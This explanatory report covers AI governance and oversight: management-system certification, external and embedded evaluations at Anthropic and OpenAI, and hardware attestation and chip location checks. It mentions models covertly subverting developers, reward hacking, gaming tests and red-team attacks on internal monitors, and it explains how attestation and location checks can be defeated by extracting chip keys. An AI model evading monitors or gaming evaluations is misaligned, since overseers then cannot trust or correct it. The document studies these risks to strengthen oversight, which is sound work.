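ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It requires an *AI management system*, a set of policies, roles and procedures for finding and handling AI risks. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, explains why it has left out any control on the standard's list, and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

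The standard doesn't set a minimum catch rate for a monitor or a maximum number of jailbreaks. Suppose Priya's electricity company requires staff to test the invoice assistant's stop button every quarter. The auditor finds four signed test reports, all showing that queued letters kept going out after someone pressed the button. The latest includes a plan to fix this by spring. The company could well keep its certificate even though the button still doesn't work, because it found the fault, recorded it and assigned someone to repair it.

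Microsoft 365 Copilot received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025, the year before the bug with confidential emails. The auditors may still have done their job well, because the certificate covers how Microsoft manages the product and does not guarantee that it is free of bugs.

Security certificates work in a similar way. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security. Many American customers ask for a SOC 2 report instead. A Type 1 report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period of months. Type 2 is therefore better evidence that a control works. But the auditor tests the controls that the company has described, within a scope the company has chosen. If that scope covers only access to the customer database, even a report that finds no problems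 is not evidence that the AI system resists jailbreaks.

### Testing a model before release

Outsiders can test a public product without permission, as FAR.AI did with its automated jailbreaks, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual arrangements at the time. Some outside laboratories ran their own tests on early versions of a model, with and without its safeguards, and several could read the model's reasoning.

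Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers could run such an experiment, so OpenAI gave its methods and results to outside reviewers, who assessed the methods without repeating the work. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

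The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and treated anything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. Even so, readers could not know whether OpenAI had declined to approve any of the testers' findings.

Tests on a nearly finished model also come too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and testing the model alone doesn't check those. Apollo Research carries out evaluations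 and so benefits from wider access, but its argument fits well with what happened in 2026.

Before then, in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also lists two exercises that tested a control directly. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities. Tests like these are better evidence of whether monitoring works than a certificate is.

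### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company, with access to its systems and staff. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such assessors.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's staff had started work. The six staff members have company equipment, office space, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

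OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, each of which has a narrower job:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months on this.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement.
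- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff | Agreed models, records and staff for each project |
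| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A set question for each assessor |
| Redaction | Categories set in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential or other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say whether it finds a redaction justified | Assessors can explain how redactions affected their conclusions; OpenAI can ask for delays |
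| Independence | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The list is narrower than "non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor sees.

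Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest published account of OpenAI's terms. It says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. This is the most serious restriction, because the purpose of working inside a company is to learn about models that nobody outside can test. The full findings still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

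Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, an engineer might casually mention that a monitor was off for a week in August. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs don't show whether it happened, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule is a fair way to avoid publishing rumours, but it will sometimes prevent Apollo from publishing something true and important.

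The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce confirms this, calling its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Its value to outsiders will depend on how much Goodfire publishes. The new terms are still a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI's written approval for every publication. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

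Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison is somewhat generous. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't ask its examiner to leave, and the examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change.

#### What METR could tell the public

A report METR published in November shows both the value of inside access and the drawbacks of redaction. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR received internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers.

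METR could also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a doubling in the speed of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

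No outsider could have discovered this from the public report, but readers can't check METR's reasoning either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is a real danger if fast progress is itself the risk, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason.

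The remaining public evidence is quite uncertain. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's main analysis of test scores gave a figure of 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers cannot check why the team settled near two, and METR acknowledged that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

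#### Whether this counts as auditing

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accountants check a company's books against detailed rules that they all know, but nobody has agreed on a method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. If the evidence also stays secret, other researchers can't improve the methods. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR has not intended to claim to have audited anything.

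Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that assessors try to confirm or refute them. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single log entry could refute this claim, but confirming it is much harder, because an assessor who finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place or relied on a monitor that missed an attempt. Assessors can use this method to expose false claims before there is an agreed standard, but how far a claim that survives can be trusted depends on the quality of the search.

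### Few assessors, and close ties

METR is embedded at Anthropic, has two projects at OpenAI, and tested both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release. If its methods miss a type of problem, that problem could go undetected at both leading developers. METR also depends on the developers' goodwill for future access.

Many of the people involved know each other professionally. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, an independence standard published by a group of evaluators, and finds large gaps. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they did last year or hope to next year. One person on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, and the correct answer to that question was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's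 own disclosures, so METR seems to have disclosed more than the question required.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose any stake held in them by a competitor of the company they assess, but it does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. There is no sign that Anthropic influences its work. But a rule that permits control by a competitor is too weak, and scientific journals have long had better ones. PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Evaluators could quickly add the same question and one about pending job offers.

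The best reply to these criticisms is that few people can do this work, and many of them learned how at the companies they now assess. A strict ban on past ties would leave independent assessors who are easy to fool. METR's record also counts in its favour, because it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and found gaps in both companies' monitoring, which an evaluator afraid of losing access would have been tempted to play down. An organisation that works inside several companies can also compare them.

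The supply of assessors is growing too. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but Anthropic will pay it, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

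Adding assessors also gives more people access to secrets that criminals and foreign governments want. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### How attestation works

An assessor can confirm what software a company runs today, but the company can change it after the assessor leaves. Attestation is an automated check that can be repeated at every connection. The machine provides a signed statement about the code it is running, which anyone with the right information can verify.

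Suppose a hospital wants an AI service to summarise patients' notes, but only on machines running a version that deletes the notes afterwards.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key that ordinary software can't read, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, it measures each piece of code before running it. The measurement is a *hash*, a short number calculated from the code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
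3. The hospital's computer sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its protected key.
5. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurement with an approved value.
6. If they match, it sends the notes, encrypted so that only the measured program can read them.

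The machine combines the measurements of several programs into one running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Because each value depends on everything before it, a program that loads later can't erase the evidence that another program ran first.

A matching measurement proves which code started on that machine, but not that the code is safe. If the approved version has a bug that copies every patient's notes into a log file, the measurement will still match. Someone has to read the code, test it and decide which measurement to approve. An attacker who takes over the program after it starts may also leave the measurement unchanged.

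Even so, attestation could solve some problems that contracts can't. A bank that has tested one version of a model could refuse to send data to any other, so a vendor could no longer change the model without the bank noticing. A regulator could check that a developer's filter was running in front of a model. But the regulator would also need to know about all the developer's machines, because a signed statement from one cluster contains no information about clusters the developer hasn't disclosed.

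Attestation is already in use. Intel and AMD build it into server processors, and Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported it since the H100. Apple uses it for some AI requests from iPhones. The company publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and the phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. In 2024 benchmarks, the H100's protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

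The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys could forge an attestation that the machine is compliant. A hospital that rents machines in a guarded data centre may reasonably accept this risk. It is a much bigger problem for a regulator, because the company that has to prove its compliance has physical access to the hardware.

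### Chip location checks and limits on computing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by buying chips through other countries. An exporter usually knows where it shipped a chip but not where the chip is now.

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its protected key, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most:

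d = 300 × t ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in Singapore on a congested network. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so the check can show that a chip isn't in mainland China but can't by itself prove that someone has smuggled it.

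Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software for this and would let customers choose whether to install it. An honest data centre might use it to track its own equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had moved or tampered with a chip. Designing a new chip takes years, so manufacturers could meet the 180-day deadline only with software that uses features the chips already have.

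Other proposals would limit what a chip can do. One design would require a signed licence, renewed every few months, for a chip to run at full speed. Another would let a chip exchange data quickly with only a fixed number of other chips. A company could still run a model on these chips, but it would be hard to train a very large one.

| Mechanism | Stage |
|---|---|
| Attestation of server code | In use |
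| Location checks that the owner chooses to install | Working software |
| Compulsory location checks | Proposed in a US bill |
| Licences that a chip needs to run at full speed | Design |
| Fixed limits on connecting chips | Design |

Nvidia's experience with graphics cards gives some idea of how long such limits might last. In 2021 it added a limiter that roughly halved the speed at which certain cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limiter from one model, and by May 2022 a mining company had restored the full speed of most of the others. Engineers could protect a data-centre chip better than a gaming card, but governments would be among those trying to unlock it.

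Location checks can also be evaded. An attacker who extracts a chip's key could put it in a cheap device near the server and send the real chip anywhere. This is difficult, and doing it thousands of times would be expensive, so the checks could still make large-scale smuggling harder. They would not cover chips already sold without the software.

Privacy is a smaller concern if the check reveals only a data centre's rough location. A system that also reported what the chip was computing could expose trade secrets or patients' data.

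The objections about security and state power are strongest against licences. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building a "kill switch" into chips would give hackers something to exploit. Nvidia had sales to protect, but a flaw in a licensing system could stop thousands of machines at once. A government that controlled the licences could also use them to punish a company or pressure another country. Even the suspicion of such a mechanism can lose a manufacturer customers, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. A location check can't turn anything off, and Congress could require one without moving towards licences.
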